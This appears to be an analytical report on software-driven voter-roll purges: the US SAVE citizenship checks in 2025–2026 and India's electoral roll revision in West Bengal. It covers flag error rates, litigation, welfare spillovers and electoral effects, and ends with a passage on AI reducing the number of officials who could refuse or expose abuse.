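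Both agencies knew about the problem. DHS had warned in its documents that gaps in the Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results", and Social Security had cautioned that anyone using its citizenship information for other purposes might find it out of date.

DHS files hold some of the most accurate records of who has become a citizen, but searching them requires a DHS number, which the software cannot always find. USCIS added passport data only after the first states had checked their voter lists. The passport data helped some naturalised citizens, but not those who had never applied for a passport.

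People who became citizens as children are also at risk. A child who is a permanent resident can become a citizen automatically when a parent does, and the family may never update the child's records. The Washington Times (2026) reported that USCIS told Congress such cases were among the most common errors, as were those involving people who were born abroad to American parents and never obtained an official record of citizenship.

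### What the searches found

By early 2026, seven states with about 35 million registered voters had published results. SAVE had flagged roughly 4,200 of those voters as noncitizens, or about one in 8,300. By spring, USCIS had processed 60 million voter checks and counted about 24,000 potential noncitizens, or one in 2,500 (Hanna, 2026, *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program*, Associated Press). North Carolina had separately checked 7.4 million registrations, bringing the total to about 67 million. The two flag rates aren't directly comparable because they cover different states and some states may have removed obvious errors before publishing.

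Local checks show that many of the flagged people were citizens, but the share varies widely:

- **Boone County, Missouri:** SAVE flagged 74 voters in November 2025, and more than half turned out to be citizens. The second name on the list belonged to a man whom the county's own staff had registered at his naturalisation ceremony.
- **St. Louis County, Missouri:** the first list had 691 names. After USCIS revised its data, 133 were left.
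- **Denton County, Texas:** of 84 flagged voters, 12 proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not, and staff had registered them by mistake.
- **Texas as a whole:** SAVE flagged 2,724 people among more than 18 million voters. Reporters found at least 87 citizens among them, spread over 29 counties.

In the 97 Texas counties that gave reporters usable figures, just over 5% of the flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. That is a minimum, because a citizen who ignores the letter doesn't count as an error. Denton's staff resolved only 26 of their 84 cases, and almost half of those were citizens. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials first learned that 11 of 97 flagged voters had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driving-licence agency, and the county later raised that number to 65.

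Maricopa County's chief prosecutor carried out a fuller check, but only of the 60 people who the county recorder said had voted illegally. Hupka (2026), in *52 out of 60 voters flagged as noncitizens in key Arizona county*, reports that 52 were citizens and eight were not.

Utah's Republican lieutenant governor also carefully reviewed the state's voter rolls. State driving-licence data left 71,314 voters whose citizenship was unclear, and SAVE cut that number to 8,836. Staff then checked the rest by hand and wrote to the 486 people they still could not verify. They confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted, according to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*. Only 52 people answered the letters, so Utah may have more than one noncitizen on its rolls.

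### Why a small error rate can produce mostly false flags

Nearly all registered voters are citizens, so even a very low error rate can flag more citizens than noncitizens. Suppose a state has 10 million registered voters, 1,000 of them noncitizens, and a search catches 900 of those. If it also wrongly flags 0.02% of the citizens, it flags

9,999,000 × 0.0002 ≈ 2,000 citizens.

Citizens then make up 2,000 of the 2,900 people flagged, or about 69%, although the search handled 99.98% of citizens correctly. If the state had 10,000 registered noncitizens and the search caught 9,000 of them, citizens would make up only about 18% of the people flagged at the same error rate. To judge its list, a county therefore needs to know roughly how many noncitizens were registered as well as the error rate.

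The average also doesn't show which voters are wrongly flagged. If 500,000 of the 10 million voters were naturalised and accounted for all 2,000 errors, the search would wrongly flag one in 250 naturalised voters and nobody born in the country.

USCIS reported to Congress that its staff reached the right answer in 98% of manual checks in 2025, down from 99% the year before. It also lowered its target from 99% to 97%. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which favours wider use of the system, called 98% pretty good for a government programme. But that figure covers only the cases that reach an analyst, and it doesn't measure what share of the people on a county's list are citizens.

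Under the earlier formula for weighing errors, an official who removed all 2,900 people without further checks would be treating a noncitizen left on the list as more than twice as harmful as a citizen struck off. Officials can usually avoid that trade-off by checking existing records again, which can clear many of the citizens. Texas did not compare its list with driving-licence records before sending it to the counties. The secretary of state's office explained that it is not an investigative agency. By May 2026, after voting-rights groups and some voters had sued, the office had asked for that comparison.

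### What happens after a flag

The same search result has very different consequences from state to state.

| State | What happens to a flagged voter |
|---|---|
| Texas | The county sends a notice, and the voter has 30 days to prove eligibility |
| Missouri, November 2025 | The state told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote while it checked |
| Kansas | The voter can cast a ballot, but officials set it aside and may not count it |
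| Ohio | The county must "promptly" cancel the registration of anyone the state identifies as a noncitizen, and the voter can restore it with proof |
| North Carolina | The county must hold a hearing before it cancels a challenged registration |

Anthony Nel, a 29-year-old college administrator in Denton County, moved from South Africa at eight and became a citizen at 16 through his parents. His notice came in a plain white envelope that he thought looked like junk mail. His passport had expired, and the new one didn't arrive within the 30 days he had to prove his citizenship, so the county temporarily cancelled his registration.

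Officials sometimes softened the rules or ignored them. The St. Louis elections board took no action against its flagged voters, on its lawyer's advice, and a clerk in Anderson County, Texas, gave people several chances to reply. When a reporter asked Missouri's secretary of state whether it was a problem to suspend voters before verifying the results, he called that a "good point". In January 2026 his office told counties to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged by mistake. It planned to give those still on the list 90 days to respond.

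### The arguments over using SAVE

Supporters of the checks point out that federal law requires states to keep accurate voter lists, yet in most states applicants only swear that they are citizens, so election offices have usually seen no proof. Texas tried using its own data in 2019 but gave up after wrongly flagging thousands of citizens as possible noncitizens. Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Ohio and Texas went to court in 2024 and 2025 because the old version of SAVE could not answer most of their requests.

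The searches can also help citizens. Maricopa County ran 61,681 voters through SAVE because of an old state error in tracking proof of citizenship. The county confirmed 58,782 of them as citizens and updated their registrations so they would receive full ballots without having to find documents. The searches have also correctly identified some noncitizens, including people who never meant to register. Removing them from the rolls protects them too, because a noncitizen who votes risks prison and deportation.

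Republican officials describe a flag as the start of an investigation. Kansas's secretary of state, Scott Schwab, who once publicly doubted that noncitizen voting was a serious problem, told Congress that SAVE was among the most important tools states have. In April 2026 Texas's secretary of state, Jane Nelson, asked USCIS to tell her office if it could confirm that people it had flagged were citizens. In the same letter she called SAVE a "critically important data set", Votebeat reported.

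Critics respond that the checks impose a real burden to solve a very small problem. After SAVE flagged 403 of Louisiana's nearly three million voters, the state's Republican secretary of state said noncitizen registration was not systemic there. The conservative Heritage Foundation's database lists just under 100 noncitizens convicted of illegally voting or registering since 1982, though convictions undercount offences. The numbers first announced also tend to fall. Iowa announced more than 2,000 suspected noncitizens in October 2024, before the expansion, and later cut the number to 277, according to Votebeat (2026). More than 70 Missouri clerks from both parties wrote that their lists of flagged voters included neighbours and colleagues they knew to be citizens.

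People who are flagged can also be referred to law enforcement. By March 2026, USCIS had referred more than 20,000 names to DHS's investigators. A letter demanding proof of citizenship may frighten someone who became a citizen years ago, even if responding takes only an afternoon.

The Maricopa and Utah results suggest that SAVE is much more reliable for confirming that voters are citizens than for identifying noncitizens. A voter confirmed as a citizen needs no further checking, but an unconfirmed voter may be a noncitizen or may just have an outdated Social Security file. Most of the harm in Texas and Missouri came from officials acting on unconfirmed results before anyone had checked them.

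### The lawsuits of 2026

The League of Women Voters, a non-profit that promotes voting, sued in September 2025 with a privacy group and several individuals. On 22 June 2026 a federal district court in Washington ruled for them. It held that DHS had no legal authority for the new system, that the system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had adopted it without adequate reasoning. DHS switched off the new features. On 7 July a federal court in Florida ordered it to restore some of them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, because DHS had promised those features in a settlement.

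Much of the legal dispute is about two federal laws. One, from 1996, requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship. Sauer argues that this duty implies a power to look in Social Security's records, and that the law overrides conflicting privacy rules. The other makes social security numbers and related records confidential if an agency obtained or maintained them under a law passed since October 1990. Sauer says this law doesn't apply, because Social Security has collected the numbers under much older law and DHS does not give them to the states.

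On 4 September the appeals court refused, by two to one, to suspend the June ruling, mainly because the government had raised its central argument about confidentiality only after losing in the lower court. The majority also doubted the argument itself. If a state submits part of a social security number and the search finds a match, Social Security sends DHS all nine digits, which DHS may not have had before. In the same 1996 legislation, Congress had expressly allowed Social Security to match numbers for checks on employees but gave no such permission for citizenship inquiries. Judge Katsas dissented, finding that the new system was probably lawful.

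On 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, the Supreme Court sided with the government in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) and suspended the June ruling until the appeals are over. Justices Jackson, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented. States can use the expanded SAVE for now, but the courts have not finally decided whether it is legal.

### When a bulk search becomes an individual removal

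In 2026 the 90-day ban on systematic removals began on 5 August, but officials can still remove individual voters. A state might search millions of records at once, find 500 doubtful names and then cancel those registrations one by one. Whether that counts as systematic has become one of the main disputes in American election law.

In August, DHS officials told Nevada's election office that they had compared the state's voter data with federal records and had "kind of already completed the systematic part", so Nevada could treat each remaining name as an individual case (Rivas, 2026, *In SAVE ruling, Supreme Court signals path to weaken key protection*, Democracy Docket). The Justice Department made a similar argument in Georgia, claiming that the rule restricts states' programmes but doesn't stop a state from acting on names the federal government sends it.

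Opponents reply that if officials apply the same test to thousands of records, they are removing voters in bulk, even if they call the removals individual. A computer match in October can be wrong whichever government ran it, and it leaves a voter little time to fix the mistake.

The more useful distinction is whether an official has evidence about the particular voter. A clerk who pulls a registration form and finds that the applicant ticked "not a citizen" has such evidence. If she cancels a registration only because a letter went unanswered, she is still relying on the bulk search, and a failure to reply is weak evidence, as Wisconsin's postcards showed. The government's reading would let a state cancel registrations on either basis in the final weeks. But a very strict reading could force a county to leave a known noncitizen on the list because a computer search first flagged him.

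The Supreme Court has given mixed signals on the 90-day rule. In October 2024 it let Virginia remove about 1,600 suspected noncitizens from its voter rolls days before the presidential election, overriding a judge who had called the removals a "clear violation" of federal law. The majority gave no reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court OKs Virginia GOP’s last-minute bid to purge alleged noncitizens* (2024). In the September 2026 SAVE decision, the majority relied on the rule to argue that reviving the system would have limited effects before the midterms. But it also cited the government's inability to make individual inquiries as a reason to revive the system, and it did not decide what "systematic" means.

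On 8 December 2026 the Supreme Court is due to hear *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota*. According to the ABA Journal, the justices will consider whether Arizona must stop systematically removing suspected noncitizens from its voter rolls during the 90 days before a federal election, and whether it can demand proof of citizenship from people who register on its own form. The Republican National Committee and the Justice Department argue that the 90-day rule doesn't cover removals based on citizenship. If they win, states would not need to describe such removals as individual. Voting-rights groups say this argument misreads both the law's wording and its purpose (Rivas, 2026, *Supreme Court must preserve protections against last-minute purges, advocates warn*).

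### Federal demands for state voter files

Most of the states that ran their lists through SAVE had Republican governments, and many Democratic-run states refused to share theirs. The Justice Department sued 29 states and the District of Columbia for their complete voter files, which can include birth dates, driving-licence numbers and social security numbers. It said it needed the files to check that states were obeying federal law and keeping accurate lists. ABC15 reported that Arizona's attorney general and secretary of state, both Democrats, said handing over the files would break state law. A federal court dismissed the case against Arizona. By 25 September the department had lost 25 such cases in a row, and no court had ordered a state to comply.

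The administration has another route that needs less cooperation. A presidential order directed DHS to compile lists of adult citizens in each state and send them to election officials. A district court blocked the order, but in August 2026 the Supreme Court let the work go ahead in *Trump v. California* (2026). In *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?* (Lucas, 2026), Jason Snead of the Honest Elections Project, a conservative group, defended the lists as a way for the federal government to avoid helping to send postal ballots to noncitizens. States do not have to use the lists, but if one did, a citizen with an outdated federal record might be missing from the list without anyone having flagged her.

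### What is known about the effect on elections

Five weeks before the midterms, the search for noncitizens had not led to enough removals to meaningfully affect the elections, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). Election experts also expected the Supreme Court's decision to have little immediate impact.

The arithmetic supports them. Take all 24,000 people flagged by spring 2026 and assume, implausibly, that every one was a citizen who lost the vote. If 60% would have voted, and had split 65 to 35 between the parties, the net shift would be

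24,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 4,320 votes.

At least 25 states ran checks, so the average is fewer than 175 votes per state. That many votes could decide a very close local race, but hardly anything larger.

Nobody has published the party preferences of the people whom SAVE flagged. Naturalised citizens come from many countries and vote in different ways, so their overrepresentation doesn't show which party lost more votes. The choice of states doesn't show this either, since a Republican state can wrongly remove Republicans. It is also unknown how many naturalised citizens didn't vote, or never registered, because they feared an investigation, and no count of removals would include them.

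No national count of removals and restorations seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the known restorations are local. In late October, Arizona's attorney general and secretary of state sued Maricopa's recorder to restore 25 citizens' registrations (Beck, 2026, *Attorney General Mayes sues Recorder Heap to restore voting rights*). Days later, about a week before the election, the attorney general announced that the county would restore them (Saksa, 2026, *Maricopa County will restore citizens’ voting registrations, Arizona AG says*).

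The evidence suggests more strongly that DHS tolerated errors than that it deliberately excluded one party's voters. DHS knew that the Social Security data could be misleading, released the system anyway, and then corrected results for at least five states. USCIS's head of verification, Brian Broderick, denied that the work was reckless or untested. The League's lawsuit concerned privacy and legal authority, so the judges did not need to decide whether anyone hoped to gain votes from the errors.

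## 2025 to 2026: software-flagged voters in India's electoral roll revision

The American citizenship checks flagged fewer than one registered voter in 2,000. In the Indian state of West Bengal, election software flagged more than one in six in December 2025, four months before a state election.

The Election Commission of India runs national and state elections and keeps the voter lists. The constitution makes it independent, but since 2023 a committee with a government majority has chosen its members. In June 2025 the commission announced a Special Intensive Revision, in which people already on the lists had to register again. Its stated reasons were rapid urbanisation, migration, unreported deaths and illegal immigrants on the lists. The revision began in Bihar and reached West Bengal that November, in a second phase that covered 12 states and territories.

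West Bengal was a major political prize. The Trinamool Congress (TMC), a regional party that most Muslim voters usually backed, had governed the state for 15 years. Its main challenger was the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

### Linking voters to a list from 2002

In the second phase, voters could stay on the list without showing documents if they or a relative were on the list from the last intensive revision, which in West Bengal was in 2002. About 3.2 million people there could not establish this link, and the Commission summoned them to hearings to produce one of 13 documents. The chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, had promised that the burden of proof was moving from citizens to the database.

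Weeks before the draft lists were due, the Commission switched on a further check of people who had made the link. The Reporters’ Collective, a group of investigative journalists, obtained internal records of it. The software recorded a "logical discrepancy" in any of these cases:

- More than six voters had linked themselves to the same ancestor.
- A parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter.
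- A grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter.
- The relative's name did not match the entry on the old list.
- The voter's gender did not fit the name given.

In mid-December this check flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, about 17% of the total, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, about 41%. The Commission kept changing the software during the revision. By 2 January West Bengal's figure had dropped to 9.5 million, with no published explanation, and it later rose again.

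The Wire, an Indian news site critical of the revision, broke down a later total of 13.4 million flagged voters. The categories below add up to more than that, so some voters must have had more than one flag.

| Reason for the flag | Voters in West Bengal |
|---|---|
| Father's name does not match | 8.5 million |
| More than six people linked to one ancestor | 2.36 million |
| Anomalies in the voter's own age | 1.93 million |
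| Gender does not match | 1.29 million |
| Parent less than 15 years older | 1.08 million |

The number of people flagged under the rule about ancestors depends heavily on its threshold. If seven siblings all name their father, the rule flags all seven. The Commission defended the rule by citing extreme cases, including one in which 389 people were linked to a single voter. But by its own figures, only 8,682 people on the old list had more than ten voters linked to them, and only 50 had more than 20. Flagging only groups of more than ten would have caught every extreme case while flagging at most about 180,000 people. The other 2.2 million or so people flagged were in groups of seven to ten, which may just be large families.

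### How spelling and scanning faults became flags

The 2002 list was on paper and mostly in Bengali. The Commission digitised it, used software to convert the names into English letters, and compared the results with what voters had entered on their forms. For example, many members of the Oraon tribal community spell their surname Xalxo in English, but the software rendered the Bengali spelling as Khalkho and recorded a mismatch.

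A person's name can also differ between documents without any mistake. Mohammed is often shortened to Md and Sheikh to Sk, and a Chattopadhyay may also go by Chatterjee. Many Muslims in the state have no fixed family name, so a title such as Begum or Khatun may appear on one document but not another. In the northern hills, some families use the clan names Subba and Limbu interchangeably. A local clerk who knew the family could have resolved most of these cases quickly.

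Misread numbers also caused problems. The Nobel-winning economist Amartya Sen received a notice because the database showed his mother as less than 15 years older than him. According to The Wire, the software had apparently confused the Bengali numeral 4 with the English 8, which it resembles. That mistake adds four years to an age, or 40 if it affects the first digit, which is enough to push a family past one of the limits. The Commission corrected Sen's record, but the same rule flagged more than a million other people. Some of their recorded age gaps may have been accurate, since very early motherhood is still fairly common in parts of West Bengal.

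Nobody had measured how often the digitised lists were wrong. A senior election official told The Reporters' Collective that they might be 95% or 60% accurate. On 29 December the Commission's West Bengal office acknowledged "sporadic errors" in the conversion and let local officials excuse people whose names they could find on the paper list. The Commission also had reason for caution from its earlier experience in Bihar, where it had dropped software for finding duplicate voters, telling the Supreme Court that many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

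### Notices signed by the thousand

Under Indian law, a registration officer in each constituency decides who belongs on the list. The Commission assured the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that these officers signed each one "after application of mind". Officers interviewed by The Reporters' Collective gave a different account. Two of them, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district, said that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day, each would have had less than 30 seconds per voter.

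The officers spoke anonymously, and two constituencies cannot represent all 294. But a senior official at the Commission's state office gave a similar account. He said officers opened the software, saw how many notices it had prepared for an area and gave the command to print them. He called it "a question of degree" whether that counted as applying one's mind.

Local staff had some freedom to overlook trivial mismatches, but many were afraid to use it. One said he delivered a notice to every flagged voter, even when the mismatch was a single syllable, because he would not take the risk. Another thought he could have spared half the people summoned in his area a hearing if he had been allowed to choose. The Commission had not told officers in writing what evidence would clear a voter, which gave them another reason to pass every case on.

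By 24 January the Commission had prepared more than 15 million notices, but only 3 million people had attended a hearing. Holding the remaining 12 million hearings by the deadline three weeks later would have required nearly 2,000 a day in every constituency. The Commission published the list two weeks late, on 28 February, with 6 million cases still undecided.

### Removals and appeals

A judicial review of those 6 million cases, known as adjudication, restored about 3.3 million people and removed 2.7 million. The Commission had already removed 5.8 million as absent, moved, dead or duplicate, and another 0.5 million after publishing the draft list. In all, about 9.1 million names came off a list of 76.6 million. According to Grover's *4 tests, 1 question*, the Commission recorded 2.4 million of those removed as dead.

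People removed after adjudication could appeal to one of the 19 tribunals the Supreme Court had ordered. Few would have won in time for the April election, and ThePrint's *Did SIR help BJP?* (2026) explains that even those who won could not vote in it.

| Date in 2026 | Appeals filed | Appeals decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3.4 million | about 2,300 |
| 7 August | 3.8 million | 82,782 |
| 23 November | 3.8 million | about 100,000 |

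The April count of decisions comes from local activists, and the August figures come from an official reply to a freedom of information request, which Chatterjee reported in *West Bengal SIR*. Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* attributes the November figures to Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners.

Of the 82,782 decisions by August, 91% ended with the person on the voter list. The share of all removed voters who were eligible may be lower, because tribunals may have started with the easiest cases and people with good documents are more likely to appeal. The figure also mixes two kinds of appeal. *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain, 2026; a lakh is 100,000) reports that the Commission told the Supreme Court in September that removed voters had filed 2.2 million appeals and that the other 1.6 million opposed someone's inclusion. Bhushan put the success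 rate for removed voters at about 93%. Even a much lower rate among the undecided cases would mean that hundreds of thousands of eligible people missed the election.

Most of the people Wisconsin's officials removed never replied, so the officials had to decide what the silence meant. In West Bengal, removed voters have filed about four-fifths as many appeals as there were removals after adjudication, though some of the appeals may come from people removed at other stages. An appeal is good evidence that the person exists and wants to vote, but it doesn't prove that they are eligible.

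On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear removed voters first and postpone the appeals against inclusion, some of which the state's chief electoral officer had filed. It also ordered more tribunals and gave priority to Kolkata, where city elections were approaching. In August the Court had said that all the appeals should be decided before the 2029 parliamentary elections, according to Roy's *West Bengal SIR*. The tribunals had averaged about 12,500 decisions a month since March. At that pace, the removed voters' appeals alone would take more than 14 years, so the tribunals would have to work about six times as fast to meet the 2029 target.

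### Which voters lost their registration

*How the Invisible Maths of Electoral Roll Revision Altered West Bengal’s Election* (The India Forum, 2026) reports that constituencies with a larger Muslim share had fewer early removals of absent, moved, dead or duplicate voters but more removals after adjudication. Researchers at the SABAR Institute, which tracked the revision, studied two constituencies more closely.

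| | Nandigram | Bhabanipur |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim share of the population | about 23% | about 20% |
| Muslim share of those listed as absent, moved, dead or duplicate | 33.3% | 22.7% |
| Muslim share of those removed after adjudication | 95.5% | 40.1% |

Two constituencies cannot represent the whole state, and Nandigram's figure is far more extreme than Bhabanipur's. But the statewide pattern is in the same direction.

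The rules offer a partial explanation. Variable spellings, titles used as surnames and large families are all more common among Bengali Muslims, so each could act as a proxy for religion even though the software never recorded it. The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 between a district's Muslim share and the share of its voters flagged because too many people were linked to one ancestor. The share flagged under the rule about young parents had a correlation of 0.64 with the share of people from officially recognised tribes. These figures compare districts, so they cannot show the religion or tribe of any flagged voter.

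The flags explain why more Muslims faced adjudication, but not necessarily why more lost their registration through it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the rates at which adjudicators removed flagged Muslims and flagged Hindus. If the rates were equal, the flags would explain the gap in removals. If the rate were higher for Muslims, the cause would lie at least partly in the hearings or in the documents people could produce.

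The evidence that the Commission tolerated errors is strong, because the Commission knew its digitised lists had faults and still sent millions of notices based on them. The evidence of deliberate design is weaker, though the timing is suspicious. The Commission added another check after the first had found few doubtful voters in Malda and Murshidabad, two Muslim-majority districts on the Bangladesh border, and the new check flagged a great many people there.

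Other evidence counts against a plan to exclude Muslims. The first check fell most heavily on areas that were dominated by the Matuas, a Hindu community, and had voted overwhelmingly for the BJP, though The Wire reports that officials pursued those cases less vigorously. The second check flagged an even larger share of voters in Madhya Pradesh, which the BJP governs and where Muslims are a much smaller minority. Nobody has published an instruction to choose the rules for their effect on Muslims or the TMC.

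### The Commission's defence and the Supreme Court's ruling

The Commission argues that the list badly needed correcting. It had not carried out an intensive revision in West Bengal for more than two decades, and it recorded 2.4 million people on the list as dead, which suggests a real problem even if some of those records are wrong. It also argues that eligible people could return through the normal legal process, and more than half of those who reached adjudication did so.

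NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, defended the revision using the Commission's data. The TMC won the five constituencies with the most deletions, and the BJP won the five with the fewest. Several constituencies also added tens of thousands of voters after February, and Sujapur added 114,000. Turnout passed 97% in some places.

These figures support the defence less than they appear to. A party can lose many voters in a safe seat and still win it. Most of Sujapur's additions must have been people restored after adjudication, because no whole district enrolled more than about 71,000 new voters. Officials calculate turnout as a share of the people still on the list, so removing an eligible voter raises the percentage just as removing a dead one does.

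On 27 May 2026, more than three weeks after the results, the Supreme Court upheld the revision as lawful. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Court also ruled that removal from the list does not end a person's citizenship, and that the Commission may examine citizenship only to decide who belongs on the list. The Court gave the Commission four weeks to send the home ministry the names of anyone it had identified as a non-citizen.

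It is unclear whether such names exist. The Commission did not list being a foreigner among the reasons for deletion in West Bengal, and it has never published a count of foreigners found. In October 2026 The Reporters' Collective's *The Electoral Roll Project* reported that the Commission had no record of the "infiltrators" whom it and the home minister, Amit Shah, had cited as a reason for the revision.

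The revision has continued in other states and drawn new complaints about software. The same project reported in October that the Commission's system had automatically generated 87,127 forms to delete voters in Uttar Pradesh without giving a reason. The state's chief electoral officer then admitted to more than 85,000 such forms. In November, the project reported that nearly 200,000 voters whom the Commission had declared dead were confirmed to be alive for village council elections.

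### Rival estimates of the electoral effect

The BJP won West Bengal with 207 seats to the TMC's 80, and 46% of the vote to its 41%. In 2021 the TMC had won 215 seats and the BJP 77. The BJP's statewide lead was about 3.2 million votes, more than the total number of voters removed after adjudication, but individual seats can be decided by a few hundred votes. ThePrint, The India Forum, Grover and Outlook India's *The Bengal Mandate And The SIR Question* each compared deletions with results seat by seat. They differ mainly in which removals they count and how they assume the removed voters would have voted.

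| Analysis | People counted | Assumed vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The India Forum, against margins | All 9.1 million removed | None | Deletions exceeded the margin in 160 seats, of which the BJP won 105 |
| Grover, against margins | 6.7 million not recorded as dead | None | Deletions exceeded the margin in 82 BJP seats |
| ThePrint | 2.7 million removed after adjudication | All for the TMC | BJP still wins 87 of the seats it gained |
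| Outlook India | 6.7 million not recorded as dead | All for the TMC | 31 BJP gains in doubt |
| The India Forum, extreme case | All 9.1 million removed | All for the runner-up | BJP wins about 117 seats |
| The India Forum, proportional case | All 9.1 million removed, at actual turnout | Split as in 2021 | BJP wins 166 seats |

Deletions could have changed the winner in any seat where they exceeded the margin, but the likelihood varies widely. In Rajarhat New Town, the BJP won by 316 votes after adjudicators had removed 24,132 people. If 90% of them had voted, the TMC would have needed 51% of their votes to win. In Kushmandi, the BJP won by 9,063 votes after about 13,500 people were removed, and the TMC would have needed 87% at the same turnout.

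ThePrint's count is strong evidence that many BJP victories did not depend on adjudication. In the 87 seats it identified, the BJP's margin exceeded the number of people removed in adjudication by 2,000 to 50,000 votes. ThePrint also found more than two dozen BJP gains where the margin was smaller than the number removed. Its count leaves out nearly 4 million other people whom the Commission removed for reasons other than death, some of whom may also have been eligible.

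Outlook India took those people into account but started from the growth in the BJP's own vote. It looked at 122 seats that the BJP took from the TMC and in which the TMC's vote had fallen. In 86 of them, the BJP gained enough votes to overtake the TMC even if the TMC had kept all its 2021 votes. In 31 of the other 36, there were enough deletions to cover the remaining gap. If the TMC had held all 31, the BJP would still have had a comfortable majority. Some of the BJP's extra votes may have come from people added to the list, which this analysis could not measure.

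Grover also tested whether the removals after adjudication exceeded the entire change in the margin since 2021, a much stricter standard that only one BJP seat met. That standard is too strict, because deletions need only exceed the final margin to decide a seat, regardless of what else shifted votes.

The India Forum's two simulations produce very different results from the same deletions. Suppose a constituency lost 30,000 names and the BJP then beat the TMC by 10,000 votes. In the extreme case, all 30,000 people would have voted for the TMC, so the TMC wins. In the proportional case, if turnout was 90% and the TMC had beaten the BJP by 50% to 40% in 2021, the restored voters add

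30,000 × 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 2,700

votes to the TMC's side, and the BJP keeps the seat.

The extreme case is an upper limit, not an estimate. It assumes that every deleted person, including those who had died, would have voted for the same party. It also applies this assumption only to seats that the TMC lost. The TMC won 53 seats by margins smaller than the number of deletions in each, and it would have lost those seats if every deleted person had voted for the runner-up.

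The proportional case is more realistic, though it too restores dead voters, and part of its result appears to be wrong. It moves 59 seats from the BJP to the TMC and 18 from the TMC to the BJP, leaving the BJP with 166. But the TMC gained no seats in 2026, so it had come first in 2021 in every seat it still held. Restoring voters who split as they did in 2021 would increase its lead over the BJP in those seats, so the BJP could not gain any of them. Without those 18 changes, the BJP would have 148 seats, the smallest possible majority in the 294-seat assembly. The apparent error also casts doubt on the other 59 changes, so neither 166 nor 148 is a reliable estimate.

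None of these analyses could fully include new voters. The Commission enrolled about 700,000 before the election but did not publish figures by constituency for about 500,000 of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to these late additions.

The BJP's victory also has good explanations unrelated to the list. Sen, in *West Bengal Assembly Election*, emphasises anger over corruption and a lack of jobs, Hindu voters uniting behind the BJP, and Muslim voters turning to other parties. In Murshidabad district, the TMC dropped from 20 seats to nine. Sen concludes that the revision played a part but did not fundamentally change the result. The seat-by-seat evidence mostly supports that view. The removals probably decided some seats, perhaps a few dozen, but the BJP would most likely have won a majority without the removals.

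### From the voter list to the food list

The BJP's new chief minister, Suvendu Adhikari, said in May that no "illegal infiltrator" would receive benefits meant for citizens. On 4 June the state's food department ordered officials to check people removed in the revision against the list for the Public Distribution System, which provides subsidised grain and other basic goods. The deadline for the checks was 15 June.

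The Reporters' Collective found that the order instructed officials to take people off the food list if the revision had classed them as dead, absent, moved or duplicate, or had removed them after adjudication. It did not instruct officials to identify foreigners. People who had appealed or had applied for citizenship under the Citizenship Amendment Act were exempt.

That second exception undermines the stated purpose. The Act offers citizenship to migrants from three neighbouring countries, including Bangladesh, but not to Muslims. A Hindu migrant who applies under it can keep his subsidised food even though he concedes that he is not yet a citizen, while a Muslim citizen whom the revision removed by mistake can lose hers if she has not appealed. The Southern grandfather clauses likewise exempted some people from a rule that did not name the group it excluded.

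The order also means that a voter who loses her registration over a misspelt name can lose food within weeks, as well as her vote in at least one election. A district official said the state planned to use the revised food list for other welfare schemes, and the minister for women said the government would check the names of removed voters before paying a monthly cash benefit to women. She too promised to spare people who had appealed or applied under the Act.

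A petition to the Supreme Court estimated that between 3.5 million and 6 million ration cards could become inactive if officials applied the link mechanically, according to Roy, in *Plea claims people not getting rations after West Bengal SIR exclusion*. The estimate was a warning, and there appears to be no official count of people who lost food. Some of those cards would have belonged to people who had died or moved away, whom any well-run food programme should remove.

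As with other lost benefits, the political effect is uncertain, because people still off the voter list cannot vote against the government that took away their food benefits, but their relatives and neighbours can.

The courts have so far dealt with the food order case by case. On 1 July the Calcutta High Court declined to suspend the removals, noting that nobody directly affected had complained (Das, *Denial Of Ration Benefits Due To SIR Deletion*, 2026). A farm labourers' union had brought the case, and the court asked the state for a report by 21 July (IANS, *Calcutta HC seeks Bengal govt report on ration, Annapurna Yojana coverage*, 2026).

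Two weeks later, Supreme Court judges said in a hearing that removed voters were still entitled to certain benefits, but referred the complainant to the High Court (Jain, 2026, *'Though Removed From Electoral Roll, You're Entitled To Certain Benefits'*). On 29 July the High Court temporarily protected one man's rations. In August the Supreme Court repeated that food benefits were a separate matter for the High Court. A remark in a hearing does not bind a ration office, and few people who depend on subsidised grain can afford a lawyer. On 23 November a petitioner was still asking the Supreme Court for a "one line clarification" that removal from the voter list does not end welfare benefits (Jain, 2026, *Petitioner Urges Supreme Court To Clarify SIR Deletion Won't Lead To Denial*).

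## What AI changes when it replaces officials' judgement

In West Bengal, software prepared the notices to flagged voters, but the Election Commission still needed officers to sign them, and some of those officers talked to reporters. If the software had sent the notices by itself, the Commission would have needed fewer people, so there would have been fewer witnesses.

### Why governments have needed their officials

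A minister cannot read every file, so clerks, supervisors and lawyers must cooperate to turn an agency against opponents. Any of them might refuse, work slowly or call a journalist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can question or refuse orders.

Suppose each official involved in an abuse has an independent 2% chance of openly refusing to take part or leaking it. With five officials, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 100 officials, it is about 87%. Five officials were enough to turn bank depositors' health codes red in Zhengzhou, and the depositors themselves exposed the scheme.

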